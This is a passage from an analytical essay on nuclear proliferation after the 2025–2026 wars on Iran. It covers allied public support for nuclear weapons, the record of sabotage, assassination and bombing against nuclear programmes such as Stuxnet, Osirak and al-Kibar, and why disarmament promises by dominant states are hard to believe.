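| Poland | 48% | June 2026: should Poland host American nuclear weapons? | Nearly half yes, almost twice the share saying no |

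These polls cannot measure the effect of the wars, because the later ones used different questions. The Turkish poll also came before the 2026 war, and the Polish one was not about a Polish bomb. Approval is not always firm. Sukin and colleagues found that strong majorities in every country they surveyed, including these four, supported a treaty banning all nuclear weapons.

South Korea has the most data. The August figure comes from a Gallup Korea telephone poll of 1,001 adults with a margin of error of 3.1 points. The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026) reports that support was 78 percent among backers of the conservative People Power Party and 60 percent among those of the governing Democratic Party. Overall support was lower than before the wars, when the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, found 76.2 percent in March 2025, the highest since it began asking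 in 2010. Asan's results include no undecided respondents, however, and leaving them out of Gallup's gives 68 percent support, almost the same as in the 2023 survey.

South Koreans' support for nuclear weapons drops when a survey question mentions drawbacks. In a 2023 survey by the government-funded Korea Institute for National Unification, support fell from 60 percent to 36 or 37 percent if sanctions would follow, according to Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament*. In a poll by the Asan Institute (2026), taken a few weeks before the war, support for having nuclear weapons in the country fell from about 60 percent to 46 percent if South Korea had to pay more for the alliance, and to 35 percent if the weapons would be in the respondent's own area.

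### Fear of attack or fear of abandonment

South Koreans' interest in the bomb has little to do with fear of an American attack. Perkovich argues that countries such as South Korea, Japan, Poland, Germany and Turkey worry more that the United States would not fight for them. The war gave South Korea new reason to worry, since Washington reportedly moved part of a missile-defence system from there to the Middle East. The August poll also followed Trump's decision to cut short joint exercises with South Korea. *Majority of South Koreans Want Nuclear Arms* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Bloomberg, which linked the poll result to doubts about American guarantees.

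That explanation is plausible but incomplete. In mid-2025, 71.3 percent of South Koreans said they trusted the American nuclear umbrella, the promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, according to *3 in 4 Americans back maintaining, increasing U.S. troop presence in Korea* (2025). Lee Sang-shin, who led the survey, concluded that support for a South Korean bomb does not necessarily come from distrust of the United States. The Asan Institute attributes that support to anxiety about North Korea and slowly declining trust. Many people may trust Washington today but want a South Korean bomb in case a later president breaks that promise.

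Either way, these allies' interest in the bomb does not support Monteiro's argument, which is about states that fear American power.

### From talk to programmes

None of the four governments has announced a weapons programme, and their technical positions differ widely. South Korea has a large nuclear power industry, but officials say it does not intend to build weapons, given the threat of sanctions. Sputnik's *民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the government announced plans for at least three nuclear-powered submarines, the first to enter service in the late 2030s. Their reactors would use low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb. The government could still change its mind if a neighbour built weapons first. Dang's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026) describes a survey by an American think tank, which found that support for nuclear weapons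 in either Japan or South Korea could rise quickly if the other acquired them.

Turkey's leaders have hinted that the country might seek nuclear weapons. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said in 2019 that he could not accept being told that Turkey cannot have nuclear missiles when others do. In February 2026, before the larger war on Iran began, the foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, suggested that international developments could push Turkey to acquire the bomb. *Turkey and nuclear weapons* (2026), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, interprets these statements as deliberate ambiguity. It also argues that public support is unlikely to determine policy, since Turkey has remained an American ally despite widespread anti-American feeling.

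The war does seem to have affected official thinking in Turkey. In *Turkey's Nuclear Ambitions in the Post-Iran War Environment*, Tol (2026) reports that Turkish officials told her they considered Iran's new leaders more likely than the old ones to seek the bomb. They were also alarmed by missiles they believe Iran fired towards Turkey during the war. Tol also cites two older worries, Israel's arsenal and the reliability of NATO, and expects Turkey to hedge while staying in the NPT. Turkey has no known enrichment or reprocessing plant, a Russian state company owns its first nuclear power station, and Tol and OSW both put a weapon at least a decade away.

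In Poland the main fear is Russia, and the practical dispute is about hosting allied nuclear weapons. President Karol Nawrocki has called for a strategy "based on nuclear potential", and former president Andrzej Duda told Euronews (2026) in September that he would like Poland to have nuclear weapons. But the government rejected hosting allied warheads in August, according to Notes From Poland's *Polish president's office criticises government for rejecting hosting of allied nuclear weapons* (2026). Rzeczpospolita's *Polacy zabrali głos ws. broni atomowej w Polsce. Wynik sondażu jednoznaczny* (2026) reports a poll in which more people supported than opposed having American warheads in Poland under the same NATO arrangement. Poland does not yet have a working nuclear power station.

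Saudi Arabia has explicitly tied its decision on nuclear weapons to Iran's. "If they get one, we have to get one," Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told Fox News in 2023, as Al Majalla's *Did Trump's war on Iran make nuclear proliferation more likely?* recalls. By that logic, a war on Iran would reduce the Saudi need for a bomb if it kept Iran from getting one, but would increase that need if it made Iran's leaders more determined. In late August 2026 the Trump administration sent Congress a nuclear cooperation agreement that could eventually allow enrichment in Saudi Arabia, depending on a joint study of whether it makes economic sense. The United Arab Emirates had to renounce enrichment in its own 2009 agreement with Washington. Tol reports that Turkish officials take the Saudi deal as a sign that the United States is relaxing its opposition to the spread of nuclear technology.

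## Can sabotage, assassination and bombing stop a nuclear programme?

A government that wants to stop another country's nuclear programme without invading can seize its supplies, sabotage its machines, kill its scientists or bomb its buildings. A programme needs fissile material, equipment for making it, people who know how to turn it into a weapon, and leaders who want one. Seizures and sabotage mostly delay the equipment. Killing scientists removes knowledge, and bombing destroys equipment and sometimes material. None of these methods stops leaders from wanting a bomb, and an attack may make them want one more.

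### Seizing shipments

The best-known seizure was of centrifuge parts bound for Libya in October 2003. The German owner of the cargo ship BBC China diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto at the request of the American and German governments. Officials there removed five containers of parts that the Khan network had made in Malaysia and shipped through Dubai. The seizure gave Britain and the United States hard evidence to use in their secret talks with Libya, and helped expose the network. But the search missed one container, which reached Libya in March 2004.

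American officials presented the BBC China operation as a success for the Proliferation Security Initiative, which President George W. Bush had announced in May 2003. More than 100 governments now endorse the initiative and promise to use their existing laws against shipments related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. John Wolf, who had been in charge of non-proliferation at the State Department, said the operation was separate from the initiative. The initiative gives its members no new right to board foreign ships on the high seas. In December 2002 Spanish forces stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, and the United States let it go because the sale was legal.

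Governments keep most seizures of goods bound for nuclear programmes secret, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. Seizures should do the most damage when a country buys its programme abroad, as Libya did. Iran learned to make its own centrifuges, but bombing may have made it more dependent on imports again. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso expect that Iran would need many sanctioned foreign goods to rebuild what it lost in June 2025 (*Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*).

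### Stuxnet and the sabotage that followed

In June 2010 security researchers in Belarus discovered Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The New York Times reported two years later that the United States and Israel had created it, but neither government has officially confirmed this.

Estimates of Stuxnet's effect differ widely. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, calculated in 2010 that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Obama administration officials told The New York Times that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that any delay was small, citing IAEA reports that Iran's enrichment capacity grew over the same period.

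These estimates measure different things. Iran had thousands of centrifuges installed but not running, so it could lose 1,000 and still produce more uranium than before. It might have produced even more without the malware, but nobody knows how fast it would have expanded. The two-year figure also came from officials with an interest in the operation's reputation.

Physical sabotage also delayed Iran, but Iran recovered. Albright and colleagues attribute to Israel the explosion that hit a centrifuge assembly centre at Natanz in July 2020 and a drone attack on a factory at Karaj in June 2021. Iran moved some of the manufacturing to Isfahan and repaired the factory. After another explosion at Natanz in April 2021, it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent for the first time. Iran was then negotiating over the United States' return to the 2015 deal and may have wanted the extra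 leverage anyway, but the sabotage gave it an occasion to start making much more dangerous material.

### Killing scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins in Tehran killed four scientists and engineers whom outside experts linked to the nuclear programme. They also wounded Fereydoon Abbasi, who later ran Iran's nuclear organisation. Iran blamed Israel, which did not admit responsibility. In November 2020 another attack killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the secret weapons programme before 2003. Israel acted openly in June 2025. Its attacks killed Abbasi, and its ambassador to France said they had killed at least 14 scientists in total.

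Such killings delay a programme less when more people share the victims' knowledge. A small project may have nobody to replace its chief designer, but Iran had been training nuclear specialists for decades and had kept records of its earlier weapons work. Its scientists resumed weapons-related research in 2024, less than four years after Fakhrizadeh's death. Killing 14 people within days may do more damage than killing one every year or two, because the victims have no time to train successors. No good public estimate of the delay exists for either case.

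Within a week of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20 percent and threatened to restrict inspections. Parliament was already considering the law, and its stated purpose was to get sanctions lifted, so the killing probably sped the law up rather than caused it. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, in February 2021. Inspectors lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops the same month. By the time of the 2025 war, they could not say how many centrifuges Iran had.

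### Osirak

Israel tried sabotage against Iraq before it tried bombing. In 1979 its agents damaged the cores of two reactors that a French factory was making for Iraq, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. They may also have killed an Egyptian and two Iraqi engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme. The reactors arrived anyway, and on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the larger one, usually known as Osirak, before it began operating. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later said the raid had delayed Iraq's programme by as much as 15 years.

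Reiter doubts that the reactor would have led to a bomb. The CIA estimated that it could make 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even a sophisticated bomb would have needed about 5 kilograms. On these estimates, Iraq would have taken from under eight months to five years to make enough for one. It would also have had to hide the work from inspectors and resident French technicians. By Reiter's account, making one bomb's worth of plutonium would have required some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods, and France could have cut off the fuel as soon as anyone noticed.

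After Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor, Saddam Hussein released a leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, so that inspectors could confirm the loss of the reactor while Iraq built a secret programme elsewhere.

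Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses Iraqi sources to argue that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme "that did not previously exist". The raid also pushed Iraq towards a slower, harder way of making fissile material. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

Jeremy Tamsett, whose argument Reiter sets out and disputes, defends the raid on the grounds that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, a slower route that it had not mastered by 1991. According to an essay on History News Network, the raid did buy time but did not dissuade Saddam. Tamsett's case depends partly on an estimate that Osirak could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli figure.

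The disagreement is mostly about what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. A former Iraqi scientist, Khidhir Hamza, said that Saddam ordered a bomb in December 1979, but several people who knew the programme have called Hamza unreliable. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises Braut-Hegghammer's evidence that the programme was drifting before the raid. However, Iraq had been at war with Iran since 1980, which might have led Saddam to expand the programme anyway, so the raid can't explain all of the later growth.

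Israel's 1981 attack does not fully explain Iraq's failure to get a bomb. In 1990 Jafar expected the new centrifuges to be ready in 1993 or 1994, and Albright later estimated that Iraq could have had enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the work. Any delay caused by the 1981 attack proved valuable because Saddam invaded Kuwait before he had a weapon, and Israeli planners could not have counted on that.

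### The Syrian reactor

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had asked George W. Bush to bomb it. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because an unannounced attack would cause "severe blowback". But few leaders condemned the Israeli raid. Israel did not officially acknowledge it until 2018, and that silence made it easier for Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. Syria bulldozed the site and is not known to have started another reactor.

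In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer offers a possible explanation for the different outcomes. A country with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive, especially if suppliers are scarce. One that can already make fissile material loses less time and may become more determined. Syria, which depended on North Korea, fits the first description. Iraq is harder to place. Its programme was also at an early stage in 1981, but it had oil money and many more engineers. Syria also fell into civil war less than four years after the raid, so there was little time to see whether it would try to rebuild.

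### Attacks that governments considered and attacks they made

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they found between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Their cases therefore include governments that planned a raid and then held back. Egypt made plans against Israel's reactor in 1967. India considered bombing a Pakistani enrichment plant at least three times in the 1980s, and Indira Gandhi once approved a strike before calling it off. The Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant in the 1970s. The United States considered attacking China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994.

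A history of violent conflict between two countries made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely. The estimated effect is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Another team reproduced these figures in 2020 from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the judgements about what counts as serious consideration.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also conclude that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deters such attacks, but Fuhrmann's case histories suggest that both sometimes do. The expected military consequences helped dissuade Washington from bombing China and North Korea, and fear of condemnation was one reason India held back. Data that group abandoned plans with actual raids can obscure this deterrent effect, because a government that dropped its plan out of fear still counts as having considered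 an attack.

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2007. Peacetime raids caused modest delays. Wartime raids were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important targets were. In 1991, for example, some Iraqi facilities escaped American bombing because Washington did not know they existed. The attacks that caused delays came well before a bomb was imminent, when international law offers the least justification for them. However, there were so few peacetime raids that this finding about timing depends heavily on Osirak and al-Kibar.

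Both of those raids had a single main target. Long before the 2025 war, Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted in an article for Good Authority that an attack on Iran was unlikely to work because its facilities were spread out.

### What the strikes on Iran destroyed

The strikes of June 2025 did more damage than that prediction implied. Using satellite images taken up to November 2025, Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran's main nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan were largely destroyed and that Iran had done little to repair them. Iran had also lost the plant that made uranium gas for its centrifuges and much of its capacity to build new ones, and it did not appear able to enrich uranium in significant amounts. Iranian officials also say the damage has stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, although Iran has an interest in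 seeming harmless.

The governments and agencies involved gave very different estimates of the delay:

| Source | Date | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | June 2025 | Enrichment sites "obliterated" |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | Ability to build weapons set back by many years |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked early assessment | June 2025 | A delay of a few months |
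| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | June 2025 | Some enrichment possible within months |
| Pentagon spokesman | July 2025 | A delay of one to two years |
| Albright and colleagues | November 2025 | Enrichment programme significantly set back, with minimal rebuilding |

Some of these assessments cover damage to buildings, while others cover the time Iran would need to make a bomb. Iran could take many years to rebuild an industry with thousands of centrifuges, but it would need far fewer centrifuges to turn its existing uranium, enriched to 60 percent, into material for a weapon. Destroying a large plant therefore might not delay a first bomb by many years.

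The 2026 war did less further damage to the nuclear programme. The IAEA reported damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant. Attacks on the Bushehr power station site damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. In June, after three months of war, the agency's assessment had not changed much, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. But inspectors had no access to the bombed sites, so the assessment doesn't prove that the new strikes achieved little.

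### The missing uranium and the uninspected plant

Just before the 2025 war, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The Associated Press (2025) reported that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, while Dumbacher, in *Better-Than-Nothing Deals*, estimates roughly twelve. The first figure implies about 44 kilograms per bomb and the second about 37. Much of the stock was probably in tunnels at Isfahan, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*.

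Nobody outside Iran has been able to check. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency a few days later. The two sides agreed in September on a way to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November after the agency's board passed a resolution against the country. Iran says normal inspections are impossible while it remains under threat of attack. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in June and September 2026, but Iran did not keep its highly enriched uranium there. Inspectors are supposed to verify such material every month, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

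Satellite images give only hints of what is happening at the Isfahan tunnels. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular traffic at the entrance, and Albright and colleagues had already spotted new barriers there that could stop a cruise missile from flying straight in. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, says Iran is not believed to have recovered its enriched uranium.

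Iran may also have an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant and did not know its exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel network that also holds much of the uranium enriched to 60 percent. Iran says the plant was attacked, but the IAEA cannot confirm this. If it survived with working centrifuges, estimates based on the damage at Natanz and Fordow overstate the delay to Iran's programme.

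Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that by the same date the agency could no longer rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. The agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. Bombing therefore reduced Iran's nuclear capabilities but also left its enemies knowing less about them, which makes a mistaken attack more likely.

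### When delay is enough

Delaying a nuclear programme has some value in itself, because it postpones the dangers of a hostile nuclear power. But to prevent a bomb altogether, something else has to end the programme before the country recovers. *The Begin Doctrine*, an Israeli assessment from INSS, mentions regime change or pressure from the great powers as possibilities, and gives Libya as an example.

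Whether an attack lowers the risk of a bomb may depend on how likely a deal, a revolution or another war is to end the programme during the delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government left alone has a 30 percent chance of trying to build a bomb and would need one year to do it. An attack raises the chance that it will try to 60 percent but lengthens the work to four years. Let s be the chance that the programme survives any given year. The chance of a bomb is then 0.3 × s without the attack and 0.6 × s⁴ with it. The attack lowers the risk only if s³ is less than one half, which means that other events must have at least a 21 percent chance of ending the programme each year. If the attack does not make the government more likely to try, even a small chance is enough.

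Iraq's nuclear programme continued for almost ten years after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, until a war ended it. In Iran, sabotage may have given the sanctions and negotiations that led to the 2015 deal more time to work, though by then Iran had many more centrifuges than it had at the time of the Stuxnet attack.

An attacker can also try to prolong the delay by bombing whatever the country rebuilds. Dumbacher calls this a "mow the grass" strategy and doubts that the American public would support it for long. The attacker must also find each new site. Iraq hid its programme after Osirak, and Iran has more reason to hide its own now than before June 2025.

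## Can a dominant state make a disarmament promise that a weak state will believe?

A negotiated deal could end a nuclear programme that bombing only delays, but the weak state's concessions are harder to reverse than the dominant state's. The weak state dismantles equipment, ships out uranium and reveals its secrets to inspectors, and it may need years to rebuild what it gave up. The dominant state lifts sanctions and promises not to attack, and it can go back on both within days. Scholars call this a commitment problem because both sides would gain from a bargain, but at least one of them cannot bind itself to keep it. Inspectors have some chance of catching the weak state if it hides part of its programme, but they cannot check whether the dominant state will keep its promises in the future.

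### Why strength weakens a promise

As Schelling pointed out, a threat works only if the target believes that complying will spare it. Scholars call the promise to spare a compliant target an assurance. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power makes a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so. Because a powerful state would easily win a war, it can readily carry out its threat, but it can also readily make a new demand after the target has given way.

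Threats by strong states often fail. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how scholars count. Those rates leave out governments that gave way before anyone threatened them.

One explanation for the failures, from *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010), is that a weak state resists to protect its reputation, because giving in once may make it look like an easy target. The stronger state could compensate it with a side payment or a smaller demand, but its own strength makes it harder to judge how much compensation is needed. In a 2016 study, Sechser found that states were more likely to resist a challenger that was nearby, had been aggressive towards them before or could project power easily. All these traits suggest that more demands may follow, but some also make the threat more believable, and the data cannot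 show what the targets were thinking. Cebul and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that a state gains nothing by yielding if it expects further demands whatever it does.

They tested part of their argument on 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. Versions of the story differed in whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and in whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had since pressed Vietnam for more. On five-point scales, Chinese superiority raised belief in China's threat by about 0.4 points and lowered belief in its assurance by about 0.2. A record of keeping its word raised belief in the assurance by about 0.3 and had no clear effect on belief in the threat.

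On balance, Chinese superiority made respondents less willing to resist. The experiment therefore supports the claim that power weakens assurances, but not the stronger claim that it makes coercion fail. Cebul and colleagues suggest that the net effect could reverse for a state whose threats everyone already believes, since extra power would mostly damage its assurances. The United States may be such a state, but they did not test this idea. Their respondents were also judging a dispute over distant islands, and had much less to lose than a government that fears being overthrown.

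Pauly uses case histories instead and calls the problem the assurance dilemma, in which whatever a state does to strengthen its threat weakens its promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. A government under pressure may doubt that promise because its opponent has other demands, because a legislature or an ally could punish it anyway, or because admitting past cheating could bring new penalties. South Africa's white-minority government refused to join the NPT in the 1970s and 1980s partly because it expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if it joined. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

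Pauly accepts that Iran's halt to its weapons work in 2003 goes against the theory, because the halt came without any American assurance. Severe fear alone can apparently produce at least a partial concession.

### What a doubtful promise costs

Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, models bargains in which a state offers a weaker rival concessions in return for not building the bomb. It need not offer any if the threat of war or the cost of the bomb already deters the weaker state, as in Debs and Monteiro's theory. Otherwise it offers concessions that match the value of the programme, and the weaker state accepts. The deal lasts because the weaker state would start building if the concessions stopped.

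In the earlier worked example, the weak state gets 10 each period while unarmed and 40 once armed, and building the bomb is worth a net 270 to it. Suppose the dominant state would lose 300 by going to war, so it would rather live with a bomb than attack. A permanent share of 27 is worth 27 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 270 to the weak state, just enough to persuade it not to build. The dominant state then keeps 73 a period, compared with 60 against an armed opponent. If it went back to giving the weak state 10, it would gain 17 for one period while the weak state built its bomb, then lose 13 in every later period. It therefore has good reason to keep giving the weak state 27.

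That reason disappears if disarming destroys the weak state's ability to build nuclear weapons. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, Spaniel (2016) gives this problem as one of two main reasons why states build the bomb even though a deal would suit both sides better. The other is uncertainty about what the weak state can do or has already done.

Suppose that each later period carries a 20 percent chance that payment stops for good. The weak state's share then falls back to 10 a period, worth 100 in total. If x is its share while the deal lasts and V is the value of the deal, then:

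V = x + 0.9 × (0.8 × V + 0.2 × 100)

For V to equal 270, x must be 57.6, so the weak state would need a larger share to stay unarmed than the 40 it would get with a bomb. The table gives the share needed at other levels of risk.

| Chance each period that payment stops | Share needed if the weak state can no longer build | Share needed if it can still build |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 27 |
| 10% | 42.3 | 27 |
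| 20% | 57.6 | 27 |
| 40% | 88.2 | 27 |
| 50% | 103.5 | 27 |

If the risk of a broken promise exceeds about 48 percent, even the whole 100 is not enough to persuade the weak state to disarm. In theory, the dominant state would still gain by giving the 57.6 needed at a 20 percent risk, because it expects to stop eventually, but few governments could defend giving that much to an unarmed enemy. The weak state would need more if its leaders expected a broken promise to end in their overthrow. If they would then get nothing instead of 10 a period, that amount rises to 75.6.

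A weak state that can still build a bomb does not need extra compensation for the risk that the dominant state will stop paying, since it can start building as soon as that happens. But the dominant state may fear that the weak state will build in secret while the payments continue. It therefore has reason to demand that the weak state dismantle its means of building a bomb, even though its promise to keep paying is hardest to believe once the weak state has done so.

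### The 2015 deal with Iran

Under its July 2015 agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran kept some capacity to enrich uranium but agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, ship out nearly all its enriched uranium and redesign a reactor that could have produced plutonium. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, a level suited to power reactors, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Some other limits would expire sooner. Inspectors could monitor the supply chain from uranium mills to centrifuge workshops. American officials calculated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. In return, the other parties lifted or suspended their nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016.

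Pauly gives assurances much of the credit for the nuclear deal with Iran. Barack Obama's administration kept missiles and terrorism out of the talks, discouraged Israel from attacking, and negotiated a law that in practice let Congress block the deal only with two-thirds majorities in both houses. Iran began secret talks with the Americans in 2012, as Israel's preparations for a strike were fading. If fear of bombing had driven Iran to negotiate, the talks should have begun earlier. But in the same year the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and cut Iran's banks off from the main international payment-messaging system, so sanctions could explain the timing equally well.

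The American promise had a weak legal basis. Congress would not repeal its sanctions, so Obama suspended them with waivers that lasted between 30 days and a year. A later president could restore many of them by not renewing the waivers. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that Obama's successor could undo the agreement with "the stroke of a pen". When Iranian negotiators asked what would happen if a Republican won the presidency, the Americans replied that agreements tend to outlast the presidents who make them, and that the rest of the world would blame Washington for leaving.

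The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water in 2016. Donald Trump's administration certified Iran's compliance twice in 2017. Trump withdrew in May 2018 anyway, objecting that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. The other parties opposed the withdrawal, but the United States threatened to penalise foreign companies that did business with Iran, and most large Western firms left the country.

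By 2020 Iran's oil exports had fallen below half a million barrels a day, less than half their level when it made concessions in 2013–15, yet this time it made no concessions. Pauly treats the contrast as close to a natural experiment, in which Iran was under more economic pressure but had less reason to think that yielding would end it. However, the Trump administration also issued a list of twelve demands that went far beyond the nuclear programme, which complicates the comparison.

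Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the withdrawal. It then exceeded them in stages, enriching uranium to about 4.5 percent, then 20, then 60. Most of these steps were reversible and seemed meant to pressure the other parties. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal in 2021, Iran wanted a written commitment that no future American government would abandon it. A senior American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make".

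### Iran's part in the failure

Iran had given its opponents reasons for distrust. It kept its enrichment plant at Natanz secret until 2002 and another at Fordow until 2009, and it never admitted its earlier weapons programme. The 2015 negotiators worked around this by accepting what Pauly calls "an agreed-upon fiction". In January 2018 Israeli agents stole about 55,000 pages of records on the weapons programme from a Tehran warehouse. Pauly finds that the records added detail but little that was new to foreign governments. Still, Iran's decision to preserve them suggests that it wanted to be able to resume the work. Its missile tests and its aid to armed groups also reduced support for the deal in Washington.

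Iran's later conduct is harder to excuse as a response to the American withdrawal. Iran had no convincing civilian need for uranium enriched to 60 percent. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection obligations, after it had failed for years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Those obligations came from the NPT, so the American withdrawal did not release Iran from them.

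Iran was observing the deal's limits when the United States left it, so its later breaches cannot have caused the withdrawal. The breaches do help explain what Iran's opponents did in 2025.

### Sanctions and attacks in 2025 and 2026

The 2015 deal protected the other parties against Iranian cheating better than it protected Iran against cheating by them. Any of them could complain to the UN Security Council of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A single permanent member could ensure their return by vetoing that resolution, and the other members could not stop it. If the others broke their word, Iran's main remedy was to stop complying itself.

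Britain, France and Germany began this procedure in August 2025, a few weeks before it was due to expire. They offered a delay if Iran resumed talks with Washington, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its enriched uranium. No agreement followed, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China called the move invalid but could not stop it.

By then Iran had also come under attack during negotiations. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, two days before a sixth round of American-Iranian talks. Trump pointed out that a 60-day deadline for a deal had just passed, so one could argue that the attack carried out a threat Iran had chosen to ignore. That argument is harder to make about the attack during the talks of February 2026, because Iran could not have met a demand for regime change by limiting its nuclear programme. Perkovich writes that a month into that war, Washington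 and Israel's demands included an end to clerical rule and the surrender of Iran's missiles. He likens the full list to unconditional surrender.

Dumbacher recalls that in April 2026 Trump promised a deal "FAR BETTER" than the one he had left. But the short-lived June memorandum again relied on waivers of American sanctions.

The threat of attack also obstructs the inspections that any new deal would need. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that in November 2026 Iran refused to discuss resuming them and urged the IAEA to keep its information confidential, after the United States had offered up to $20 million for details of the nuclear programme. Iran may have other reasons to keep inspectors out, but a government that expects more bombing has an obvious reason not to reveal where its uranium is.

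### What Ukraine was promised

People who doubt disarmament promises often cite Ukraine as well. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, not to use force, nuclear weapons or economic coercion against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They also promised to ask the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, to help Ukraine if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons.

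None of them promised to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on "assurances" in the English text because "guarantees" would have suggested a commitment like NATO's, although the Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that means guarantees. Russia broke its promises when it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money, but the memorandum did not oblige them to fight.

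Ukraine's experience is weak evidence about the promises of a dominant state, since its attacker was a powerful neighbour rather than the dominant one. It is better evidence of how little protection a weak state gets from outsiders who have not committed to defending it.

Ukraine might not have been able to keep the warheads. Perkovich argues that it had no choice but to give them up, because Russia could plausibly have attacked to take them. Chatham House acknowledges the practical obstacles to keeping them but thinks Russia would probably not have launched a full-scale invasion of a nuclear-armed Ukraine. Both may be right. A working arsenal might have deterred Russia in 2022, but Ukraine would first have had to hold on to one through the 1990s.

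### Making a promise harder to break

The 2015 deal would have been more durable as a ratified treaty, mainly because the two-thirds of the Senate needed to approve it would have included many Republicans. But American presidents have also left ratified treaties. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and in 2019 Trump left a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

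Pauly suggests a more modest change, letting sanctions expire on a fixed date unless a government acts to continue them. Presidents would no longer need to keep renewing waivers, but a hostile Congress or president could still impose new sanctions.

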